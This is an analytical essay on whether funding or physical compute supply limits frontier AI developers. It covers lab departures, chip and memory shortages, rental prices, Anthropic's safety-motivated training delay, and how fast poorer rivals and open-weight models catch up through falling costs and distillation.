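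Inflection is the hardest case to explain by cost. It raised $1.3 billion in June 2023 and planned a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips. On March 7, 2024, it released a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Twelve days later, two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, left for Microsoft, and most of the staff followed. Inflection had hardly had time to spend the money it had raised. Its chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users but brought in little revenue, so the founders may have expected the next, larger fundraising to fail. They may simply have liked Microsoft's offer. Either way, a little more money in March 2024 would probably not have kept them.

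The departures probably didn't slow the race much. Google made Character.AI's co-founder Noam Shazeer one of the technical leaders of Gemini, and by 2025 Google was back at the front of the field. Nobody can measure how much he contributed to that, but he was still developing advanced AI, with far more compute than before. Adept's chief executive, David Luan, went on to run a new AI agents lab at Amazon.

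Suleyman's group had a slower start because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own until the two companies renegotiated in October 2025. For a year and a half, the researchers who left Inflection may have contributed less to the race than if they had stayed. Britain's competition authority examined Microsoft's deal with Inflection and concluded that losing Inflection as an independent company would not substantially reduce competition.

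### xAI and its owner's other company

Musk's AI company, xAI, spent about $7.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to figures Bloomberg published. It raised $20 billion in January 2026, and SpaceX bought it a month later. So xAI had not run out of money, though $20 billion doesn't last long at frontier prices. Musk's stated reason for the merger was to build solar-powered data centres in orbit. SpaceX was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which would give xAI's work a new source of funds.

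Because Musk controlled both companies, he didn't have to persuade an outside lender that AGI was near. By October, he said SpaceX had secured $40 billion of debt for chips and data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

Yet SpaceX was also renting compute to Anthropic, including all of Colossus 1. It was renting out more than 220,000 chips, so either it had more than its researchers could use or it valued the rent more than the work they could have done with them. The merger kept xAI going, but Anthropic, a competitor, now uses some of the compute that Musk had bought for xAI.

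### Queues for chips, memory and power

Anthropic's customers have felt the shortage of compute. In late March 2026, some of the heaviest users of Claude used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Muppidi and Huang quote Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, who said in September that finding enough computing power was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress". Brown also said there was a huge shortage of the power and labour needed to meet demand. This points to limited supply, whereas a compute bottleneck alone could also reflect a lack of money.

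Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies the supply of compute, explained to Scientific American why suppliers can't simply make more. He said TSMC, which manufactures most advanced AI chips, can't afford to run a factory below about 80% of its capacity, so when AI companies ask for many times more chips, it doubts that the demand will last. Makers of gas turbines, which many new data centres need for power, have the same doubt after a decade without market growth. Memory makers want to expand but lack clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, and the few companies that can build them have no free capacity.

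Memory prices show how severe the shortage became. Altman said in November that computer memory prices had risen five- to sevenfold, according to GamesRadar+'s *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman insists everyone should "be able to buy*. *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Micron, a large memory maker, had already committed more than three quarters of its fiscal 2027 output and couldn't see when supply would catch up. Micron's quarterly revenue had risen almost fivefold in a year.

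Building time also matters. Epoch AI argued in 2025, in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and using the result. A modest expansion may fit into existing buildings, but a larger one needs new buildings and power plants, and a still larger one needs new chip factories. Longer waits also make projects harder to finance, because companies have to commit money further ahead of revenue.

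Money can shorten some of these waits. Muppidi and Huang report that Anthropic bought data-centre equipment itself to speed up construction. It also turned to neoclouds and former cryptocurrency miners, which already had land and power and could bring capacity online sooner than Amazon or Microsoft.

### The opposite claim

*Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, a sponsored article in The Information, reports a panel with executives from the neoclouds Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. According to the article, a gigawatt costs up to $50 billion, and meeting demand in 2030 could take almost $7 trillion of investment. But these high costs don't show that money is scarce, and a builder with all the necessary money would still have to wait for turbines.

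The executives made weaker claims than the title. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that capital markets would always finance construction under contract to investment-grade customers, those that rating agencies consider safe borrowers. Marc Boroditsky of Nebius said his company could borrow on the strength of Meta's credit because Meta had promised to buy any chip capacity Nebius didn't sell to others. Charles Fisher of Lambda called the difficulty "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", since customers arrive much faster than anyone can build.

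Their companies benefit from persuading lenders that demand is safe. Still, Robbins's remark is useful because it implies that money is plentiful for data centres that Meta will rent but may be scarce for those rented by a young AI company.

### How to tell the two shortages apart

When supply is scarce, buyers with money compete for a fixed number of chips. Prices and rents rise, suppliers' order books fill up years ahead, and even old chips stay in use. When money is scarce, customers place orders they can't pay for, and lenders ask for a larger spread, which is the extra interest they charge over the rate on safe government debt. Finished servers may go unsold, and rents may fall.

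Both sets of signs can mislead. Rents can fall because new supply has arrived, and spreads can widen because lenders have lost confidence in one borrower. Heim also notes that AI companies would rather ration subscribers' usage than raise prices, so a shortage can be worse than subscription prices suggest.

The signs also apply to different periods. Today's chip rents depend on how many chips companies ordered a year or more ago, while today's loan terms affect the data centres that will open in one or two years. High rents and wide loan spreads can therefore occur together. If lenders pull back now, they may prolong the chip shortage.

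Altman raised a different problem with order books at an event held by the news outlet Semafor on November 16. He said that many companies now make AI chips, and that many of them expect to sell most of their output to OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others. If OpenAI and Anthropic together will buy 10 gigawatts of chips in 2028, but four chipmakers each expect to sell them 4 gigawatts, the chipmakers will reserve memory and factory time for 16 gigawatts. Their suppliers will see full order books and a severe shortage, although nobody will buy 6 of those 16 gigawatts.

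Altman had a stake in the matter. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘Heroes have flaws’* that he had reportedly made similar remarks to executives at Samsung, which sells memory. A buyer benefits if its suppliers fear a glut. He also said that data centre construction was solid and that over the past year there had been "way too much investor demand and not enough supply". At the time, OpenAI was having trouble filling its own funding round.

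Duprey reports that Nvidia expects AI labs relying on its balance sheet to provide about a quarter of its business next year. Those orders show that the labs want chips, but not that they could pay for them without Nvidia's help.

### The signs in November 2026

Sellers still reported shortages. AMD said demand exceeded its supply, and Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centres, was taking orders for 2028. On Nvidia's November earnings call, Kress, then its interim chief executive, said cloud companies were using all of their Nvidia capacity. Customers renewing leases on older Hopper chips were paying up to twice the original price, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*.

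But some rents had begun to fall. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* cites an index in which the rent for Nvidia's B300 chip fell for the first time after a long rise. In another price series, reported in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), rents for two similar chips moved in opposite directions in the same week.

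| Nvidia chip | Change in rent | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | up 160% | January to October 2026 | Asianet Newsable |
| B200 | up 120% | January to October 2026 | Asianet Newsable |
| H100 | up 35% | January to October 2026 | Asianet Newsable |
| B300 | up more than 60% | from launch to November 2026 | IT之家 |
| B300 | down 7% | end of October to late November | The Business Times |
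| B300 | down 5.7% | week to November 28 | EconoTimes |
| B200 | up 4.7% | week to November 28 | EconoTimes |

The data are rough. The B300's hourly rent is $7.19 in one series and $10.85 in the other, and the January to October figures come from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Even at $7.19, the rent was 58% higher than a year earlier, so November looks more like a slight easing than a collapse.

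The drop needn't mean that anyone had run out of money. The founder of the company behind the $7.19 figure blamed it on new American rules that stopped Asian data centres from renting advanced chips to Chinese clients. The data centres' owners then offered their spare capacity to American buyers, which would add to supply in the United States.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus that tested the belief that demand was insatiable. SpaceX cut its rents for Nvidia's Blackwell chips by as much as 35%, according to a note from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026). Five weeks earlier, Musk had said that customers were hounding SpaceX for more compute.

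The borrowing costs of neoclouds are a clearer sign of scarce money. Waters puts the yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds at about 18%, roughly 13 percentage points above the 4.93% then paid on ten-year US government debt. Yet banks were arranging a $4.5 billion loan for CoreWeave tied to a contract with Meta, as Robbins's remark would suggest. Waters writes a personal newsletter with a gloomy view of the industry, so his figures deserve some caution, but the pattern matches what the panel said.

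OpenAI also showed signs of lacking secure funding for compute it had ordered or planned to order. The title of Gardizy's article, *OpenAI’s AI Chip Deal With Broadcom Hits $18 Billion Financing Snag*, indicates that the company's plan for custom chips ran into trouble. Earlier in 2026, according to The Next Web, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, warned colleagues that OpenAI could struggle to fund its future compute agreements if revenue didn't grow faster.

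The largest technology companies could still borrow, but they too had come to depend on lenders. According to figures from the research firm GlobalData, reported by IT-Online, capital spending exceeded cash from operations by $61.8 billion at Amazon, $5.4 billion at Oracle and $4.8 billion at Google's parent, Alphabet. Microsoft and Meta still had cash left over. The supply of chips and power probably limited the largest companies more than money did, though a long closure of the bond market would now affect some of them.

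Chinese developers had some money but couldn't get enough chips, the opposite of CoreWeave's problem. A rack of B300 chips that sold for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly cost $2.8 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Chinese customers had also ordered more than 6 million of a weaker card that Nvidia may legally sell them, at least twice as many as it could reportedly make in 2027. American law kept buyers in China from getting chips that sat unsold in Singapore.

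Anthropic is the hardest company to classify. Money was not its limit in November, since its public offering had raised $81 billion, and Muppidi and Huang report another $63 billion of debt financing shortly before that. Spare chips in Asia might have eased its shortage of computing power, but a few thousand chips scattered across several countries can't replace a gigawatt campus for a large training run.

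### Anthropic's postponed training run

On November 30, eleven days after its listing, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the main text-prediction stage, for its next frontier model. The start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks that Amodei said he would extend if safety work had not progressed enough by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

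Amodei gave safety as the reason. He wanted time to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy, and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as people intend. He said no particular incident prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models. Some of them went to alignment projects.

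Saving money is unlikely to be a hidden motive. Anthropic had just completed the largest public offering on record. It must also pay for much of its compute even if that compute goes unused, so leaving chips idle for six weeks would save little.

A shortage of chips is harder to rule out. If the machines for the run were late, calling it a safety delay would make Anthropic look better. Anthropic could also earn revenue during the delay by using the chips to serve customers. But no report suggests that the machines were late, and a chip shortage would not require the company to move 100 specialists to other work. On the public evidence, the limit was Anthropic's willingness to proceed, and more money or chips would not have started the run in November.

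Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and had studied Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in six weeks as it had made in twelve weeks the year before.

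## Whether falling costs keep poorer competitors in the race

The leading American developers may be only months apart, but others have far less to spend. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). People who doubt that spending determines how fast developers advance reply that poorer developers can wait for costs to fall.

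### Cheaper capabilities and a dearer frontier

Training a program to recognise the objects in a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a similar example for language models. Training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of rented compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. By then OpenAI had moved on to the far more expensive GPT-4.

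Old capabilities became cheaper while the best model became more expensive, because the leaders used each saving to train something larger and then added more money. The cost of a frontier training run still grows about 3.5-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, a dollar spent on AI chips has also bought about 1.49 times as much performance each year since 2023. Together these give:

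3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

This is close to the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch measures in training compute. Better training methods then make each operation achieve more.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling compute costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys a better model. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) made the same distinction earlier for training data.

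Suppose a new method makes training four times as efficient. A firm with $100 million can now do what used to take $400 million, and a firm with $1 billion can do what used to take $4 billion. The poorer firm can train models it couldn't afford before. But the richer firm has gained more in absolute terms and still has ten times as much effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). If a new capability appears only at a higher level of performance, the richer firm will usually reach it first.

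This simple version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the new method at once, and that firms use only models they train themselves. The first two assumptions overstate how well followers can keep up, because large developers have raised their budgets faster than others and keep many of their methods secret. OpenAI, for example, described the architecture and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. The third assumption understates how well followers can keep up, because they can often download or imitate a model that someone else paid for.

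A ceiling on useful performance would also help poorer competitors. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have improved them little since. Nobody knows of a comparable ceiling for general-purpose models.

### How fast a given capability gets cheaper

Epoch can measure chip prices fairly directly, but estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary widely. The most quoted estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which uses a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of training text. The paper treats better methods as equivalent to extra parameters and text, growing at a steady rate each year, and finds the rate that best fits models from 2012 to 2023. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given error halves about every eight months, nearly a threefold improvement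 a year. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold a year from a 2024 study.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, and then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is how good its methods and data are. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models of one generation share the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of:

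e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very sensitive to k, which was estimated from only twelve models. The estimated improvement is fourfold a year with k from Llama 2 alone and twentyfold with k from Llama 3.1. The full range runs from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. Analyzing the models with the best methods for their time, rather than the most capable ones, raised the central estimate to ninefold.

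The compute needed may fall even faster for a follower, because it only has to match something that already exists. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach each level of capability. From 2023 to 2025, that amount fell 16-fold a year by one method of averaging and 60-fold a year by another. Both figures may be too high, because newer models are more often tuned to do well on benchmarks and because test questions leak into training text.

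| Source | What became cheaper | Improvement a year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Main training stage, 2012 to 2023 | about 3× | about 2× to 5× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training, most capable models | about 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training, models with the best methods | about 9× | 3× to 40× |
| MIRI | Matching an existing capability | about 20× expected | 2× to 200× |

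Prices for using models give some independent support for the lower figures. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark result falls five- to tenfold a year, and attributes about threefold of that to better algorithms after accounting for competition and cheaper hardware. Amodei's guess in 2025, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, was about fourfold.

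*The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, found published estimates of yearly gains in training efficiency ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its author guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. He thinks much of the gain comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Some of it may appear only in large training runs, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured far smaller gains in small ones.

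### How long a tenth of the budget takes to catch up

These rates give a rough estimate of the follower lag, the time between a leader and a poorer rival reaching the same capability. Suppose the rival always has one tenth of the leader's budget. When the leader first reaches a capability, the rival can afford only a tenth of what it costs.

From then on the rival's position improves in two ways. Its budget grows s times a year, and each dollar achieves g times as much each year, because of cheaper chips and better methods together. After L years, what it can achieve has grown by a factor of (s × g) to the power L. It catches up when that factor reaches ten:

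(s × g)^L = 10

L = ln 10 ÷ ln(s × g)

With s at 3.5 and g at 4, L is 0.87 years, or about 10 months. A rival with half the leader's budget would need about 3 months, and one with a hundredth would need about 21. Each tenfold cut in a rival's budget adds about 10 months, whatever the budget was before.

If both firms freeze their budgets, s becomes 1 and the lag rises to about 20 months. Effective compute grows through both rising budgets and rising efficiency, and a freeze removes about half of that growth rate. The leader still has exactly ten times as much effective compute, but the follower takes about twice as long to reach the leader's current level.

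The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes between how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. With steady growth, the two lags are equal. On the day of a freeze, the first is still 10 months, but the second rises from 10 months to 20.

The table repeats the calculation for other rates of improvement. Its last two rows combine Epoch's figure for chips with the sixfold estimate from Ho and colleagues and MIRI's twentyfold one.

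| Yearly gain per dollar (g) | Lag if budgets grow 3.5-fold a year | Lag if budgets are frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 10 months | 20 months |
| 9× | 8 months | 13 months |
| 30× | 6 months | 8 months |

A freeze matters much less when efficiency improves quickly, provided that efficiency keeps improving without larger budgets.

The formula also holds only if the rival's budget keeps pace with the leader's. Suppose two firms start level, but the leader's spending grows 3.5-fold a year while the other's stays flat. With g at 4, falling costs alone still let the second firm reach every capability eventually, but it falls almost six months further behind the leader each year.

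### A $1,000 model against the frontier

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) reach a more hopeful conclusion about almost the same situation. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year and hardware 1.4-fold, so a dollar achieves about four times as much each year for both developers.

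They measure the gap in prediction error, which depends on effective compute (C) as follows:

error = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can remove the 1.7 of error, because human text is partly unpredictable. Multiplying compute by ten removes only about 30% of the remaining, avoidable error. At first, the leader's growing budget opens a gap in error between the two developers. After a little over three years, both have removed so much of the avoidable error that the gap starts to shrink.

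In their equation, the gap in error between the leader and the small developer peaks at about 0.20 and shrinks to about 0.09 after ten years, although the leader by then spends more than 300,000 times as much. Measured in time, however, the gap keeps growing. After ten years the small developer has reached the level the leader passed almost five years earlier. The same results support both the prediction that poor developers converge on the frontier and the prediction that they fall ever further behind it. The choice between the two predictions depends on whether small differences in error matter.

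Gundlach and colleagues offer some evidence that falling costs do little to keep poorer competitors in the race. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the gap between the best model overall and the best low-priced model has narrowed. But developers still had to pay to train those cheap models. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. They call those data inconclusive.

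Small differences in accuracy per step matter more on long tasks. An AI model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without a mistake 37% of the time, compared with 13% for one that gets each step right 98% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues also find that the leader in their model keeps its advantage for longer when a task has more steps.

They also name cases in which their conclusion may fail. Their equation describes models learning to imitate a fixed body of human text. Developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers and on text produced by other models, so a richer developer's models might learn things that the human text doesn't contain. In direct contests, such as attacking and defending computer systems, a slight advantage can also decide the outcome. People who expect AGI to bring a decisive win are usually thinking of cases like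 these.

If the equation holds all the way to AGI, it weakens the motive to race more than it helps a poor developer win. The leader would still reach AGI first, but its rivals would soon have something nearly as good.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

Investors had to judge in a single day whether falling costs would keep poorer competitors in the race. DeepSeek had released a language model called V3 in late December 2024. On January 20, 2025, it followed with R1, which generates a long chain of reasoning before answering and came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests. The training cost given in the V3 technical report, $5.576 million, spread quickly.

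DeepSeek calculated that figure by multiplying 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The hours covered the main training stage, an extension that let the model handle longer texts, and a short final stage. DeepSeek said the total left out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also left out salaries and the purchase of the 2,048-chip cluster, and it couldn't cover R1, which came later. In a paper in *Nature* that September, DeepSeek put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, again counting only the training.

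The rule of thumb for training gives a similar picture of V3. The model uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about ten times as much compute as training GPT-3, so $5.6 million was a believable price for the final training run. But many people compared that figure with the billions that American companies were spending on whole data centres.

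On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, erasing about $590 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Broadcom's shares fell by about as much, and the power company Vistra lost more than a quarter of its value. Sellers apparently reasoned that if a good model cost $6 million, developers would need far fewer chips and far less electricity. That reasoning accounts for the access effect but ignores the performance effect. Some investors may have sold for the better reason that developers would struggle to earn back the money they spent on a lead that a rival could match within months.

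The large buyers of chips did not cut their spending. Two days after the crash, Zuckerberg stood by the plan Meta had announced the Friday before the crash, to spend $60 billion to $65 billion on capital projects in 2025. Microsoft kept to its plan to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Alphabet and Amazon announced large increases the following week, and all three companies in the table raised their plans again during the year.

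| Company | Capital spending in 2024 | Plan for 2025, early in the year | Plan for 2025, in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $52.5 billion | about $75 billion | $91–93 billion |
| Amazon | about $83 billion | about $100 billion | about $125 billion |
| Meta | $39 billion | $60–65 billion | $70–72 billion |

These figures show that the richest buyers saw no reason to spend less when a poorer firm demonstrated how to do more with the same money. They don't prove that cheaper training caused the increases, since Meta's plan predated the crash and the companies also wanted capacity for paying customers.

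Amodei argued at the time that V3 was roughly what the trend predicted. He said DeepSeek had come close to matching American models seven to ten months older for much less money, but that the savings were far smaller than people were claiming. He runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter controls on chip exports to China, so he had reasons to play down the achievement. But DeepSeek later sought money to buy more compute, which supports his account.

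### How far behind the followers are

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were open-weight models, so anyone can download and run them. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, and *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how open-weight models became central to Chinese developers' efforts to catch up. Most of the strongest open models now come from companies with much less compute than the leading American ones, so how far open models lag behind the leading models is a rough measure of what a small budget can achieve.

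Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average in October 2025, and about four months behind in May 2026. Both lags are much shorter than the 10 months in the formula. With budgets growing 3.5-fold and g at 4, a four-month lag would imply that the followers had about 40% of the leaders' budgets, which is hard to reconcile with what they spend on compute.

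The measured lag probably understates how far open models trail the frontier. Epoch AI also found an average gap of 8 points on its capability index, which is roughly seven months of progress at the frontier's pace of about 14 points a year since late 2024. If an open model matches the frontier shortly before the leaders release a much better model, the lag in months looks short even though the gap in points is wide.

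SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading developer finds a new approach and jumps ahead, others work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next jump. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, notes that every four to six months a new open model prompts claims that the gap is smaller than ever. An observer who measures the gap just before a jump will overestimate how well the followers are keeping up.

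The gap also depends on the task. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Government testers in Britain and the United States then examined its hacking skills. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report the results:

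| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the model took full control of a browser component, out of 41 | 0 | about 20 |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would see a smaller difference. Even so, a model that seemed to match the leaders on general benchmarks did much worse than they did on a long, difficult task.

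Liang reportedly estimated that DeepSeek, with about a twentieth of the leaders' computing power, lags them by 12 to 18 months. This agrees better with the formula, which gives a lag of about 14 months.

### A discount that someone else pays for

Followers can also do better than the formula predicts through distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. The follower sends a stronger model many thousands of questions, collects its answers and sometimes its reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. It doesn't have to discover which data and methods lead to good answers, because the leader has already paid to find out.

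Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. According to Epoch's newsletter, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT was an early model with narrow abilities, so the same ratio may not hold for a frontier model.

Suppose distillation cuts the cost of matching the leader to a third. The rival with a tenth of the leader's budget then has to make up a factor of only 3.3, and its lag falls from 10 months to about five and a half. A tenfold saving would give no lag under the formula, which is impossible because the follower has to wait for the stronger model to exist and then needs time to query it and train its own. Distillation therefore doesn't help the follower reach anything first, however large the saving.

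The discount also depends on access to the leading models. Fast Company Middle East reports that someone allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to learn how it works. Developers can block such accounts, hide their models' reasoning or keep their best models private for longer. Governments can also restrict access. In June 2026 the United States required Anthropic to obtain licences before offering its two most advanced models to foreigners, and the company temporarily withdrew them from everyone because it couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign. A developer that relied on questioning those models would have had to stop.

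Outsiders don't know how much of the followers' speed comes from distillation. If much of it does, the followers' low costs depend on the leaders' spending. If the leaders ran out of money and stopped improving their models, the followers could still catch up with the last models released, but they would then have to pay closer to the full price for further progress.

### Following, leading and the value of second place

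A May 2025 forecast by Epoch AI shows how differently falling costs affect followers and leaders. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a frontier amount at the time, will rise from about 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. Over the same period, the number of models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run grows by only 11% a year, to 11 in 2030. The historical trend behind the 11% is weak, and Epoch's alternative projections range from 3 models to 56. Across that range, far more developers can afford to train a model at an earlier frontier scale than at the current one.

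Woodward and Rogoyski similarly conclude that most countries can afford to run capable models on their own machines, using open weights if necessary, but that only a few can train new ones at the leaders' pace.

Falling costs therefore help poorer developers keep following the leader, but they aren't enough to put them in front. A poor developer could still get ahead if the leader stopped for longer than the lag between them. Anthropic's six-week postponement is too short for a rival 10 months behind to overtake it, though one of the other American leaders might. A poor developer might also find a better method and keep it secret. With a tenth of the leader's budget, it would need a method more than ten times as efficient, and it would have to finish its model before the leader worked out how to copy the method.

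A firm that doesn't expect the winner to take all can see being 10 months behind as a good business position. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models handle many routine tasks well enough and can cost up to 50 times less. Among poorer developers, falling costs therefore do most to keep in business those that don't think the race will have a single winner.

Those developers can still affect the leaders' budgets. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from its newest models, so it has only a short time to earn back what each one cost. If customers switch to cheap copies sooner, or decide that the previous generation's capabilities are enough, the leader will have less revenue to spend on the next model and will find it harder to persuade lenders.

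## Whether the research that matters can be done on a small budget

A developer with little money that copies the leaders' methods stays behind them, but it might overtake them with a better method of its own. Its chances depend on how much compute it takes to find such a method and show that it works.

### The case for cheap research

Some of the most important ideas in AI needed little hardware. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current boom, on two graphics cards made for video games. Five years later researchers at Google developed the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, on one machine with eight chips. Barnett (2025) calculates in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that the training runs in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total. A modern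 chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish them in about 28 hours.

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence, used such examples in a November 2025 interview with Patel to argue that good research needs some compute, but not the largest computers. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he expected another age of research from 2026. He thought making models a hundred times larger would help but not transform what they can do.

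Sutskever had pushed for scaling at OpenAI, so his change of emphasis carries some weight. But he also runs a company with much less compute than its rivals, and he has to persuade investors that this doesn't matter much. Even he accepted that more compute helps a developer trying to build the best possible system. He claims that a small lab can find the crucial idea, but that doesn't settle who can afford the compute to use it.

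The usual reply is that nobody knows whether an idea is good until somebody tests it at the scale where it will be used. A change may help a small model but not a large one, or the reverse.

### Gains that appear only at scale

According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from the same MIT group as *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, looks for the individual improvements behind that figure.

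Researchers took a small modern transformer, swapped one component at a time for its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most swaps raised the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the standard design for language models before 2017, which reads text one token at a time. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the switch from LSTM to transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

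Most of the 22,000-fold gain was therefore missing at small scale. The group next trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. It was about 8-fold at a fairly high error and 29-fold at a lower one. Extending the two trends to the compute that developers were using in 2023 gives:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and training text
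- 2.6-fold from all the tested changes that help equally at every scale

Together these gains increase efficiency about 3,360-fold. The two that depend on scale account for 88% of the total, counting each doubling equally. For a developer limited to training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain over the period might be only 20-fold, less than the gain the group attributes to better chips over ten years.

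These figures are a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3. The group did no experiments on training data, and it says that more careful tuning could narrow the gap between the two designs. But the two scale-dependent gains still made up most of the total even when the group raised or lowered the difference between the two trends by 25%.

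The results are stronger evidence about who benefits from an idea than about who can find it. The transformer already beat the LSTM about eightfold in tiny models, so eight chips were enough to notice the advantage. Developers with large budgets then gained far more from the transformer than those with small budgets did. A lab with a small budget would have much more trouble finding a method that makes small models worse and large ones better. The group raises the possibility that such methods exist but can't confirm it.

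*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because their employers were building large models. If money became scarce, more of them would presumably look for methods that suit small ones. Nobody can tell from the historical record how much they would find, because leading developers' budgets grew throughout the period.

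### What it costs to find an improvement

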